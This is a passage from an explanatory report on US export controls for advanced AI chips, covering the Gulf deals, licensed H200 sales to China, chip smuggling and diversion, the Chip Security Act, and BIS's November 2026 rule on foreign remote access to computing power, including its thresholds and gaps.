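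- how it would keep Chinese equipment and suppliers out of the data centre
- its training and procedures for complying with export controls.

The item on Chinese equipment would have stopped G42 as it was before the Microsoft deal.

An approved company had to accept inspections by American officials. It could use the chips only at its own authorised sites and could not pass them to anyone else in the country. Every six months it had to send BIS an inventory of the chips, an account of how it was using them, and a list of its customers and what each was doing. BIS could add conditions, such as a limit on the computing power that customers from certain countries could use, and could revoke the approval at any time.

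Approval also depended on the host government. The applicant's government had to give the United States assurances about the safe use of the technology, and officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments considered the country's export controls. A well-run company could therefore be refused because its country's controls were weak.

BIS expected only about ten applications. Few companies could have met the terms, and the customer list was probably the hardest term for a cloud provider to meet, because its customers don't expect a foreign government to see their names. The half-yearly reports covered both the chips in stock and who was using them over the network, which a chip count alone doesn't show. BIS abolished the programme in November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

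### The AI Diffusion Rule's country tiers

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which controlled model weights as well as chips. It required a licence for chip exports to any destination and sorted the destinations into three groups. The law firm Hogan Lovells sets out the terms in *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025).

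| Group | Members | Treatment of chip exports |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured | The United States and fewer than twenty partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan | No national cap, and no licence needed for most buyers who certified that they would not pass the chips on |
| Middle | Most of the world, including the Emirates, Saudi Arabia and NATO members such as Poland | Presumed approval up to a national cap, then presumed denial |
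| Restricted | China, Macau and other arms-embargoed countries | Presumed denial |

The cap for a middle country was 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP) for 2025 to 2027. A chip's TPP is roughly the number of trillions of operations it performs each second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The cap therefore allowed about 50,000 H200s per country over three years. A government that gave the right security assurances could get up to twice as much. Small buyers could also each import the equivalent of about 1,700 H200s a year without a licence.

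Headquarters mattered here too. A French subsidiary of an Emirati company could not use the exemption for buyers in France.

The data-centre authorisation remained in two versions. A company from a favoured country could win approval for sites almost anywhere, but it had to keep at least 75 per cent of its AI computing power inside the favoured group and could put no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside it. Such a company with the equivalent of a million chips could therefore install at most 70,000 in the Emirates. An American company also had to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States. A company from a middle country could get approval only for named countries, with a limit for each.

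These limits were meant to keep most of the world's AI computing power in the United States and among its close partners, but they would have strained relations with countries that had done nothing wrong. The rule put Poland and Switzerland in the same group as states that Washington suspected of leaking chips to China. Companies were due to comply from 15 May 2025, but on 13 May BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. It argued that the rule would have held back American innovation and offended dozens of countries by giving them second-class status.

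The older requirements stayed in force, so the Gulf states still needed licences for advanced chips. The announcement came the week President Trump visited Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the Emirates, and from then on governments set the terms for Gulf buyers mainly through talks with each other.

### The Emirati and Saudi deals

During that trip, the United States and the Emirates agreed on a framework for AI cooperation. Nvidia announced that Humain, the Saudi state-backed AI company, would buy its Blackwell chips, beginning with 18,000. Blackwell chips are one generation newer than the H200.

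The licences took longer. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised sales to G42 and Humain of the equivalent of up to 35,000 Blackwell chips each, on condition that both companies met security and reporting requirements.

In July 2026 BIS went much further for the Emirates alone. Under the rule that it published as the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), the country moved out of the groups of states that raise concerns about missiles and chemical weapons. It joined a group of close partners, which would normally have ended the licence requirement for advanced chips. BIS kept the requirement anyway and exempted buyers that it approves by name:

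- Emirati government agencies, but not state-owned companies or government contractors
- G42 and its cloud computing company Core42, which Akin Gump's *BIS Upgrades the UAE From Country Group D to Country Group A* identifies as the two approved Emirati companies
- certain American AI companies and their subsidiaries in the Emirates.

The final recipient and every end user need approval, but a broker that handles the paperwork does not. If G42 bought chips for a data centre and let an unapproved company use them, the sale would still need a licence. Approval also doesn't override the rules against particular uses and users, such as weapons programmes or companies on the Entity List.

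G42 and Core42 have until 6 April 2027 to become "U.S. companies" or apply to keep their approval. The rule's preamble doesn't explain what "U.S. companies" means. Registering in Delaware would be easy, but it would not change much if their headquarters and owners stayed in Abu Dhabi. Elsewhere in the chip rules, BIS looks at a company's ultimate parent. Moving G42's headquarters to the United States would be a remarkable step, since the UAE's national security adviser chairs the company.

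MGX, which has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, did not get on to the list, but BIS said it intended to look favourably on licence applications involving MGX.

BIS justifies the rule mainly by citing the Emirates' status as a Major Defense Partner, their help against Iran, and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States, which have little to do with what happens inside a data centre. It also mentions the country's export controls and an American export control officer stationed there, and Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) notes the Emirati commitments to protect sensitive technology. New applicants will face a case-by-case assessment that includes their record of compliance. BIS does not mention customer lists or half-yearly reports like those of 2024 in the preamble, although each company's entry can limit what that company may receive.

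This may be less lax than it looks, since American officials had been examining G42 for more than two years by then. But outsiders can't tell what G42 had to promise, whereas under the 2024 rule at least the questions were public.

The November 2026 rule kept this arrangement. Exports of advanced chips to the Emirates need a licence unless every relevant party is on the approved list. These terms are tighter in one respect than those for Singapore and Malaysia, because the exemption for companies with an American parent in those two countries does not apply in the Emirates, where American companies must also be on the list. Saudi Arabia has no approved list, so Humain still depends on licences.

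### China: the conditions of January 2026

In December 2025 Trump said that he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved customers in China. BIS implemented this with a rule in the Federal Register (2026) that took effect on 15 January. If an exporter meets the rule's conditions, BIS reviews its application case by case, but approval is not guaranteed.

To meet the rule's performance test, a chip must have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and exchange data with its memory at less than 6,500 gigabytes a second. Memory speed matters because a chip that gets data too slowly cannot use all its processing power, especially when running a model that answers users' questions. The rule names two chips, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. The H200 passes easily. The MI325X passes narrowly, with a TPP of about 20,900, so officials presumably set the limit just above it. Nvidia's Blackwell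 chips are well over both limits. The chip must also have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out, so companies cannot design new chips to fit under the limits.

Exports of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the maker has shipped to American customers for use in the United States. The exporter must also show that its Chinese orders will not delay any American order or take up factory capacity that would otherwise serve American buyers.

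The volume cap counts shipments from the date the chip first went on sale until the date of the application. If Americans had bought a million H200s over two years, Nvidia could send 500,000 to China even if Americans had stopped buying them. The cap would therefore be largest for a popular chip that American customers have started to replace.

Before export, an independent laboratory in the United States must confirm that the chips perform as the application states. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial stake in the deal. It may test a sample of each batch, and it chooses the sample itself.

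TSMC makes the H200 for Nvidia in Taiwan, but the new policy covers only exports from the United States, so the chips must enter the country before going to China. The importer pays a 25 per cent tariff when they arrive, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The US constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may be one reason the government taxes imports instead.

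The exporter must send BIS a description of how the Chinese buyer will vet its customers, so that armed forces, intelligence services and listed companies can't use the chips remotely. It must also describe the buyer's physical security and list the intended remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran. A buyer that rents out computing power must promise not to transfer model weights trained on the chips to anyone not named in the application, unless BIS agrees.

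That last promise is odd for a company like Alibaba, which rents out computing power and also publishes the weights of its own models for anyone to download. Read literally, the promise would bar Alibaba from publishing any model it trained on these H200s.

The buyer's checks are weak because the buyer would mostly be screening for use by its own government. Chinese law obliges companies to support state intelligence work. A cloud provider in Shenzhen can turn away a customer with an army address, but it could not realistically refuse a request from the security services and would be unlikely to tell Nvidia about one. BIS says it will routinely confirm what applicants certify, using whatever methods it thinks appropriate.

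### What reached China

Very few Nvidia H200 chips reached China for seven months. In July 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported that more buyers had American licences but that deliveries were negligible. By then, part of the obstacle was that Beijing was issuing import licences one case at a time.

The first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, came in August. Each company could apparently buy up to 100,000 chips under its American licence, but most of them had to stay outside the mainland, as James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. That requirement is hard to reconcile with the American rule, which still presumes denial when a Chinese company wants chips for a data centre abroad. Placing the chips in Hong Kong may have resolved the conflict, because American export rules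 treat the territory as part of China while Beijing's import controls treat it separately from the mainland.

Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers by the autumn. According to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, and around 600,000 more were in Hong Kong pending Beijing's permission to enter mainland China. Nvidia reported selling $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October.

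If the $2.4 billion had paid for all 600,000 chips, each would have cost $4,000, a small fraction of an H200's price. Unless one of these figures is wrong, most of the Hong Kong stock must have been sold in another quarter or not yet sold.

On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said without giving a reason that the company had stopped shipping the licensed chips to China and had no plans to resume. So the most important limit on H200 sales in 2026 came from the Chinese government, and the January rule did not cover it.

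### Checking after the sale

Once a server has left the country, BIS relies on visits and paperwork. In an end-use check, an official visits the address on the licence to check whether the machines are there and whether the company is using them as it said it would. This works well for a few racks of servers, because an inspector can compare serial numbers with the exporter's records in an afternoon.

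Inspectors in China need the cooperation of the Commerce Ministry, which has often been slow to give it. Since October 2022, if a government prevents a check for 60 days, BIS can put the company on a list of parties it could not verify. If the government prevents the check for another 60 days, BIS can add the company to the Entity List. That gives Beijing a reason to allow visits. But even when inspectors find all the servers in the right building, they can't tell from that who is logged in to them.

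Reporting could fill that gap, and the 2024 data-centre rule used it that way. The January 2026 rule requires nearly all its evidence before the chips leave. It does not require the buyer to report regularly afterwards, though BIS can add that requirement to an individual licence.

The alternative is to use the chip itself to verify its location. In the usual proposal, a trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key stored inside it, and the server measures the delay. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so each millisecond of the round trip allows at most 100 kilometres of distance. If a server in Singapore receives the reply in 5 milliseconds, the chip is within 500 kilometres, so it could be in Malaysia but not in China.

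A smuggler can delay the reply but can't speed it up. A slow reply proves nothing by itself, because a poor connection could also cause one, so officials would have to decide what to do about chips that never reply quickly. The method also fails if somebody extracts the key, and it shows where a chip is but not who is using it. Chips in data centres with no internet connection would need another check.

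### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. It would require chipmakers to track the location of their advanced processors and tell the government if they suspect that a prohibited user has obtained them (Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen, 2026, *US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO*).

The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March 2026, as quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported chips. The mechanism can be software, hardware or just periodic inspections at the buyer's site, so the bill is less strict than it sounds. Rehman, a blogger who says she has no legal background, objects that "periodic" does not mean "unannounced". A buyer who knows when the inspectors are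 coming can arrange to have the right machines in the room. The objection is fair, but it would carry less weight if the department chose a location signal instead.

The industry has objected mainly on technical grounds. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic sponsor of the bill, said in an MIT Technology Review interview that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment.

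Nvidia itself has since undercut the objection. At the end of November 2026 it said it would require foreign "neocloud" customers, companies that rent out AI chips, to install software that can show the location of their processors in a US government audit (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). Such software is a weaker safeguard than a key inside the chip, because a dishonest customer controls the machine it runs on, but the requirement shows that large-scale tracking is practical for customers who cooperate.

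The bill's supporters have interests too. Three companies that wrote to Congress in its favour develop location technology.

The bill was not yet law in early December 2026. The Senate had put it into its version of the annual defence bill with two other measures. One of these, the AI Overwatch Act, would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Eastland reports that on 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, was the last leading lawmaker to agree to keep all three in the final text. Both chambers still had to pass that text, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. The White House had offered technical comments without endorsing the measures, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

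### How many chips are diverted?

Nobody knows how many AI chips are smuggled into China. In the best-known estimate, published in June 2025 by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist put the number for 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of 140,000. They worked largely from press reports of particular deals and from judgements about how much smuggling such reports miss, and the top of the range depends heavily on those judgements. If the median is about right, smugglers delivered more chips in 2024 than licensed buyers are known to have received in the mainland in 2026, since ten companies with 10,000 each would have only 100,000.

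The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a study that found numerical patterns in the published weights of leading Chinese models. The patterns suggest that the developers trained the models on Blackwell chips, which the United States has never allowed Nvidia to sell to China. Anyone can download the weights and repeat the analysis, so this evidence is harder to dismiss than an anonymous tip. But it can't show where the chips were, and a Chinese developer could have rented Blackwells in Malaysia without smuggling anything. The study is good evidence that the controls did not keep Chinese developers from using these chips, though it is weak evidence of how many crossed the border.

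Court cases provide the firmest facts about chip smuggling, but they cover only smugglers who were caught. Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, and his company Hao Global pleaded guilty to smuggling in a case that the Justice Department made public in December 2025. Between October 2024 and May 2025, they exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. They falsified shipping papers to hide what the goods were and who would receive them, and more than $50 million of the money came from China. In a related case, according to prosecutors, workers at American warehouses replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company.

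The Justice Department announced Hsu's plea on 8 December 2025, the same day that Trump said he would allow H200 sales to China. Some of the chips Hsu had been smuggling were H200s.

In a larger case, American prosecutors charged three people in March 2026 with illegally moving $2.5 billion worth of servers and AI technology to China, according to an NBC report relayed by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. Sputnik is a poor source, but the charge is on the public record in the United States. If the servers cost $50,000 per chip, $2.5 billion would buy 50,000 chips. If prosecutors are right, one group would have moved several times the lowest estimate for all of 2024, though possibly over more than a year.

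Some companies are under suspicion but have not been charged. Senator Pete Ricketts has raised security concerns about Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed, a Singapore company. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) evidently shares the general worry about the region. In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), it cites a higher than normal risk of diversion as the reason for its new licence requirement in Singapore and four other countries.

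### Do chip sales create dependence or a stronger rival?

Supporters of selling argue that customers who build on American chips come to depend on them. Engineers write their programs for Nvidia's software, and switching to another maker means rewriting and retesting a lot of code. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, lobbied for months, arguing that keeping American companies out of China would give their Chinese competitors the customers and the money to improve their products. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, said in January that controlled H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

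Opponents answer that Chinese AI developers' greatest shortage is computing power, and that a chip trains a model just as well whether or not its owner depends on the seller. When BIS introduced the data-centre authorisation in 2024, it warned that adversaries were using AI to improve military planning, surveillance and electronic warfare. Republican Senator Jim Banks and Democratic Senator Elizabeth Warren want Congress to close every route by which China gets advanced chips, including sales that BIS has licensed.

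The effect of selling H200s to China depends largely on whether they replace Chinese chips or add to the total. If Huawei can make as many chips as Chinese companies want, each American sale takes one from Huawei, and the supporters are right about the main effect. If Huawei already sells everything its factories can produce, it loses nothing when Nvidia also sells to China, and China ends up with more computing power.

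The evidence points towards a shortage. Chinese companies face growing demand for computing power, according to AsiaOne. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that the November limits on renting chips abroad set "everyone back in China", which suggests that those chips are hard to replace. But Beijing left hundreds of thousands of H200s in Hong Kong to push companies towards Chinese chips. It was willing to go without computing power now to avoid depending on Nvidia later, so it seems to take seriously the supporters' argument that sales create dependence. That undermines the argument as a reason to sell, because a government that sees dependence coming can limit imports to the number that helps it most and keep its own chipmakers in business.

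The argument works better in the Gulf. The Emirates have no chip industry to protect, and G42 gave up Huawei equipment and Chinese investments to get American chips. But it made those concessions when it still needed Washington's permission for every shipment. Now that G42 can buy without a licence, Washington's main hold over it is the threat to withdraw that right, and the chips already in Abu Dhabi would keep running if it did.

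## Foreign customers who rent computing power: the American rule of November 2026

Until November 2026, a Chinese AI developer that couldn't buy Nvidia's best chips could apparently rent them legally from a data centre in another country. Since 2023 BIS had required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world "for" a company headquartered in China. But The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) points out that the rule did not specify whether a chip in Malaysia is "for" a Chinese company that only rents time on it. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked among the largest importers of American AI chips.

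In January 2025, Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis said on the podcast ChinaTalk (*EMERGENCY EDITION*) that the Chinese company ByteDance was a top customer of Oracle, Google and several other cloud providers. He said Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, roughly what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024, and that much of it was for ByteDance and other Chinese companies.

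### Why renting did not count as an export

In January 2009 BIS concluded in an advisory opinion that the EAR do not cover the supply of computing capacity over a network, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". BIS reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS treated hosted software similarly. A foreigner's use of a program on an American server was not an export as long as she could not download the program and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

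The reasoning is correct in a limited sense, because the chip does not move. But people want chips for their calculations, and a renter gets the same calculations as an owner. The main difference is that the provider can cut off the renter's access.

In May 2025, BIS made renting computing power riskier but did not ban it. Under a policy statement summarised in Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025), anyone supplying advanced chips to a cloud provider had to treat the training of AI models for Chinese-headquartered customers as a warning sign of weapons or military-intelligence use. A foreign company that trained models that could support such uses could be added to the Entity List.

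The opinions still apply to ordinary cloud computing. The November 2026 rule makes an exception for large amounts of advanced computing power.

### Two earlier attempts to close the gap

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American cloud providers to establish who each foreign customer was and who owned it, much as banks do, and to make their foreign resellers do the same. Providers would also have had to tell the department when a foreigner's use of their machines could produce a large AI model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks.

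The proposal relied on emergency economic powers instead of export law, and it did not require a licence for ordinary rentals. Its main weakness was that it covered only American providers and their resellers, so a customer who didn't want to answer an American company's questions could rent from an independent Malaysian company.

The department took comments until April 2024, and no final rule is known to have followed. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the Biden order that called for the model-training reports, but he left in place his own order of January 2021, which called for the identity checks.

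The Remote Access Security Act would change the statute to let BIS control foreign adversaries' remote use of technologies such as AI chips through cloud services. The House of Representatives passed it by an overwhelming majority in mid-January 2026 (Li, 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*). BIS had lobbied for the bill, but by late November it had not become law. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless the Senate passes it, alone or as part of another bill.

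### Why the rule controls the chip

BIS issued the rule without the bill. BIS (2026) announced it in mid-November and said, unusually, that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it and directed BIS to issue it. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that the government was divided. The rule took effect when BIS published it on 19 November, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that Commerce used its authority under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to skip the usual advance notice and comment.

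The new section 744.24 of the EAR restricts advanced chips rather than the rental of computing power. Requiring a licence for rentals would have been simpler, but BIS had itself advised that a rental moves no item, and Congress had not given it clear power over services. A company needs a licence to export, reexport or transfer an advanced chip, or a server containing one, if it knows that the chip is going to a data centre that provides a large amount of computing power to certain customers. Whoever sells or holds the hardware must apply for the licence, not the Chinese customer.

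For chips sold after 19 November, the rule is a fairly ordinary use of BIS's powers. BIS already restricts what foreigners may do with other exported items. The rule is harder to justify for chips already abroad. BIS says that switching a chip from a permitted use to a prohibited one is a "transfer (in-country)", so the switch needs a licence even if the chip never moves and its present owner had no part in the original sale. The law firm WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the authority for every part of this, especially if the rule amounts to licensing a service.

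Sellers that ship without a licence must now tell the recipient that a later switch would need one. The usual exemption for foreign products with little American content does not apply when someone in the supply chain knows of a prohibited use, so a foreign manufacturer cannot avoid the control by building American chips into its own servers.

### Counting to 12 million

BIS applies the same headquarters test to a data centre's customers as to chip buyers. The control takes effect when a data centre gives customers from Macau or Country Group D:5 access to chips with a combined TPP of more than 12,000,000.

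Nvidia's H100 has a TPP of about 16,000, so 750 of them reach the threshold. Suppose a company in Osaka rents 500 H100s to a software company in Shanghai. That is 8 million TPP, so no licence is needed. The Osaka company then rents the same customer 300 more from its site in Fukuoka. If the two sites are linked, the total is 12.8 million, and a licence is needed. If they aren't, the sites count separately, at 8 million and 4.8 million, both under the threshold.

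Data centres are "linked" if they are networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A digital connection is enough, so data centres in Osaka and Fukuoka can be linked despite the distance between them.

If the Osaka company orders the 300 chips for this customer, the supplier needs the licence before shipping them, provided it knows about the plan. If the chips are already in Fukuoka, in use by a Japanese laboratory, the Osaka company needs the licence before it switches them to this customer.

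The control applies to chips going to a data centre that "is providing" access above the threshold. Read literally, this wording requires a licence for every new advanced chip sent to that data centre, including one meant for a Japanese hospital. This may be why Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) suggests operators consider separating the computing power they rent to restricted customers from the rest.

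The National Law Review works out how many units of common hardware exceed the threshold:

| Hardware | Approximate TPP per unit | Units needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 (Blackwell) | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 |

This is a small amount of hardware. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a small buyer import more than twice as much each year without a licence, though that limit applied to purchases and the new one applies to access. The new threshold is less than 1 per cent of the 100,000 H200s that Washington was willing to let ByteDance and Tencent each buy.

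BIS will review applications above the threshold case by case, so crossing it does not mean refusal. The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) points out that BIS hasn't said which factors it will consider.

### Customers behind the customer

The rule covers computing power that goes "to or for" a restricted company, so using an intermediary does not avoid it. If a Singaporean start-up with no Chinese owners rents 800 H100s and uses them to train a model for a Chinese bank, the computing power is for the bank. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the rule also covers a customer that takes part in such training or provides models to a restricted company.

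A chip seller can't know this without asking, so under the rule it should obtain the data centre's records of its customer checks, including checks on whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. The seller must be able to produce these records for BIS.

If the data centre refuses, or says it can't provide enough information, the seller has to treat this as a red flag, the EAR's term for a warning sign. If the seller ships without resolving it, the law presumes that the seller knew about a prohibited use. The licence requirement depends on knowledge, so without this presumption sellers would have an incentive to ask as little as possible.

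Data centres have good reasons to refuse, though, because their customer lists are commercially valuable and the seller asking for them may also supply their competitors. The 2024 authorisation, since abolished, asked data centres to send such lists to BIS, which they may prefer to sharing them with a seller. As a compromise, an outside auditor could inspect the list and certify the result, but it isn't clear that BIS would consider that sufficient.

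### The 90 days, and the years before

Data centres that were already providing this much computing power to restricted companies must get a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November, or "face future export restrictions".

The threat is probably vague because of a legal difficulty. An operator that rented 2,000 chips to a Chinese company in October and still does so in March has not changed how it uses them, so it is hard to say what it has transferred. WilmerHale notes that the rule does not identify which prohibition these licences would lift. BIS can still refuse the operator more chips, and a cloud company that can't renew its hardware will not stay competitive for long. The rule also doesn't say what happens to an operator that applies in time and is refused or gets no answer.

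BIS also claims that some of these arrangements were already illegal. In its view, the 2023 rule required a licence when a restricted company bought the chips or was the "exclusive or primary" remote user of a data centre, meaning that it used more than half of the computing power. BIS says that companies that broke the rule should report themselves.

Morrison Foerster calls BIS's account of past deployments contestable, and The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* reports that until 16 November it was not illegal for such data centres to serve Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. BIS has some grounds for its position. The 2009 opinion was about the service a cloud provider sells, whereas the 2023 rule was about selling the chip, and a chip bought to serve one Chinese customer is arguably "for" that customer. But BIS did not make this clear at the time. In May 2025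 it described training for Chinese companies only as a red flag for weapons and military intelligence, which was odd if many of the chip sales behind that training already needed a licence.

This leaves operators in an awkward position. If they report themselves, they may be admitting to something that was lawful, but applying for a licence to continue also reveals to BIS what they have been doing.

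### The exclusion for recommender systems

No licence is needed if the data centre provides the computing power only for a commercial recommender system, a program that ranks, filters or suggests products or content. Online shops and social media apps use such systems. A system that generates text, images, software or other new content doesn't qualify. The supplier must still tell BIS who the customer is, how much computing power it gets and what checks the supplier made.

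The exclusion fits the rule's stated purpose of making it harder for companies from these countries to "train advanced SI models" (SI, or "super intelligence", is the rule's term for AI). The exclusion would help a company like ByteDance, whose main product chooses videos for people to watch.

But ByteDance also trains chatbots, and the same chips can do both jobs. An operator that rents out whole servers often can't see what its customers run on them, so it would have to rely on the customer's word or install monitoring that the customer might not accept.

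The exclusion may also be less certain than it looks. Katten noticed that under the rule's preamble, operators that serve recommender systems can continue for 90 days and then need a licence, which contradicts the regulation itself. The regulation's text normally prevails over its preamble, but an operator with a large contract would want BIS to confirm that it does here.

### Five more countries

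The rule separately requires a licence for advanced chips in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, even if no Chinese customer is involved. This brings the number of countries with such a requirement to about 45, and the commerce secretary can add more. In each case BIS will consider American security and foreign policy, how well the country's own export controls work, and whether its officials cooperate.

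According to a second article in The National Law Review (2026), the exemption for American-owned recipients depends on monthly reports, which must list the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any additional end users, the exact product, its TPP and the quantity.

This exemption does not cover section 744.24. Microsoft can bring chips into Malaysia without a licence, but it needs one to rent 800 H100s there to a Chinese company. Even so, a Malaysian cloud company has to apply to BIS and wait, while an American rival in Malaysia only fills in a form. The Straits Times calls the result in Singapore a two-tier environment.

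One argument for the difference is that American courts have jurisdiction over an American parent company. But Patel named Oracle and Google among ByteDance's suppliers, so American ownership has not meant fewer Chinese customers.

### Ways round the rule

The rule's clearest gap is in the United States itself. Section 744.24 does not apply to a chip in a Virginia data centre, because the chip has not been exported, so under the rule a Chinese company can go on renting it. American officials can at least investigate that data centre without asking another government, and they could cut off its customers by other legal means. But the rule was supposed to stop Chinese developers from training advanced models on American chips, and the location of the chips does not affect how good the models are.

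Splitting orders avoids the threshold only in some cases. Buying chips in small batches does not help a data centre, because the threshold measures access rather than shipments. Nor can a customer avoid it by renting through several subsidiaries at one site, because they share an ultimate parent.

The customer could instead rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators. Each operator would supply 11.2 million TPP, just under the limit, and the customer would have 7,000 chips with more than nine times the threshold's computing power. This would be poor for training one large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly and connections between distant sites are slow. It would be quite good for answering users' questions or running many small experiments, which don't need the chips to work together. If the customer connected the sites itself, BIS might treat them as linked,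 but the operators might not know about the connection.

BIS can respond by sending a supplier an "is informed" letter. That would help once BIS had found such a pattern, but no single operator would see the pattern.

Hidden ownership is a harder problem. The preamble mentions "corporate restructurings or spinoffs", and the required checks cover indirect ownership and control, so the rule should catch a Chinese group that puts a new Singaporean company between itself and the data centre. It is less likely to catch an owner who exists only on paper, or a foreign reseller that secretly passes on its capacity.

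The presumption of knowledge is also more effective against data centres that refuse to open their records than against those that falsify them. A refusal raises a red flag, but a neat set of false records may not, and a seller with no reason to doubt them can probably show that it did not know. Banks have had the same problem with customer checks for decades. But forgers make mistakes, and each false record is evidence that investigators could find.

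Another question is who does the checking. On 1 December Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told Parliament that his officials "do not even know who is importing these chips", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. He has asked Washington for a list of the buyers.

The investigation of Megaspeed, the Singapore company whose dealings with Nvidia worried Senator Ricketts, shows how slowly information can travel between governments. Singapore began investigating the company in February 2025 over suspected false declarations about servers. In CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions*, the digital minister, Josephine Teo, says that Singapore learned only around June that BIS also wanted to inspect Megaspeed's shipments, and that the American server maker Supermicro had given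 Singapore very little help. Washington has since blacklisted several companies connected with Megaspeed, as well as a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba.

The strongest argument that the rule can be enforced is that BIS does not need to inspect every data centre. Only a few companies design advanced chips and not many more build servers with them, so BIS can press those companies to question their customers. Large, honest operators will probably comply, and a Chinese developer that needs tens of thousands of chips in one place would find it hard to avoid them. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), the Commerce Department will also watch for countries that tolerate evasion and could restrict imports from them or add companies to the Entity List.

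These measures should make large-scale renting harder, but BIS won't learn from them who is using a given chip on a given day. The monthly reports record shipments, and the customer checks happen mainly at the time of sale. If an operator takes on a new Chinese customer six months later, BIS depends on the operator to report it.

### Reactions

Much of industry's published reaction has come through its lawyers. WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low, and Morrison Foerster urges companies to use the comment period to challenge both the threshold and the way BIS adds up linked sites. Katten advises data centres to ban restricted use and resale in their contracts and to reserve the right to audit and suspend customers. It also tells lenders to check a project's customers before financing it. The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) reports calls in Malaysia for clearer guidance to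 help companies with the stricter licensing.

Malaysia has the most to lose in South-East Asia, according to the bank CIMB. CIMB's worst case assumes that data centres are disrupted for six months and postpone a quarter of the capacity under construction, which would reduce economic growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points. That is a small loss for an economy that grew 5.5 per cent in the third quarter of 2026. The disruption would be more serious for the data-centre industry, since data centres and cloud projects made up more than a third of the investment that Malaysia approved in the first nine months of the year.

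Malaysia's government first asked the United States for clarification. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that the government would notify 117 approved data-centre projects once Washington officially communicated the requirements. A week later the second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, said "We will comply" in an interview carried in The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. He also played down the effect, arguing that Western companies dominate the country's large data centres and use them mostly for their own needs. This fits poorly with Patel's account of Malaysia, although Patel was speaking almost two years earlier.

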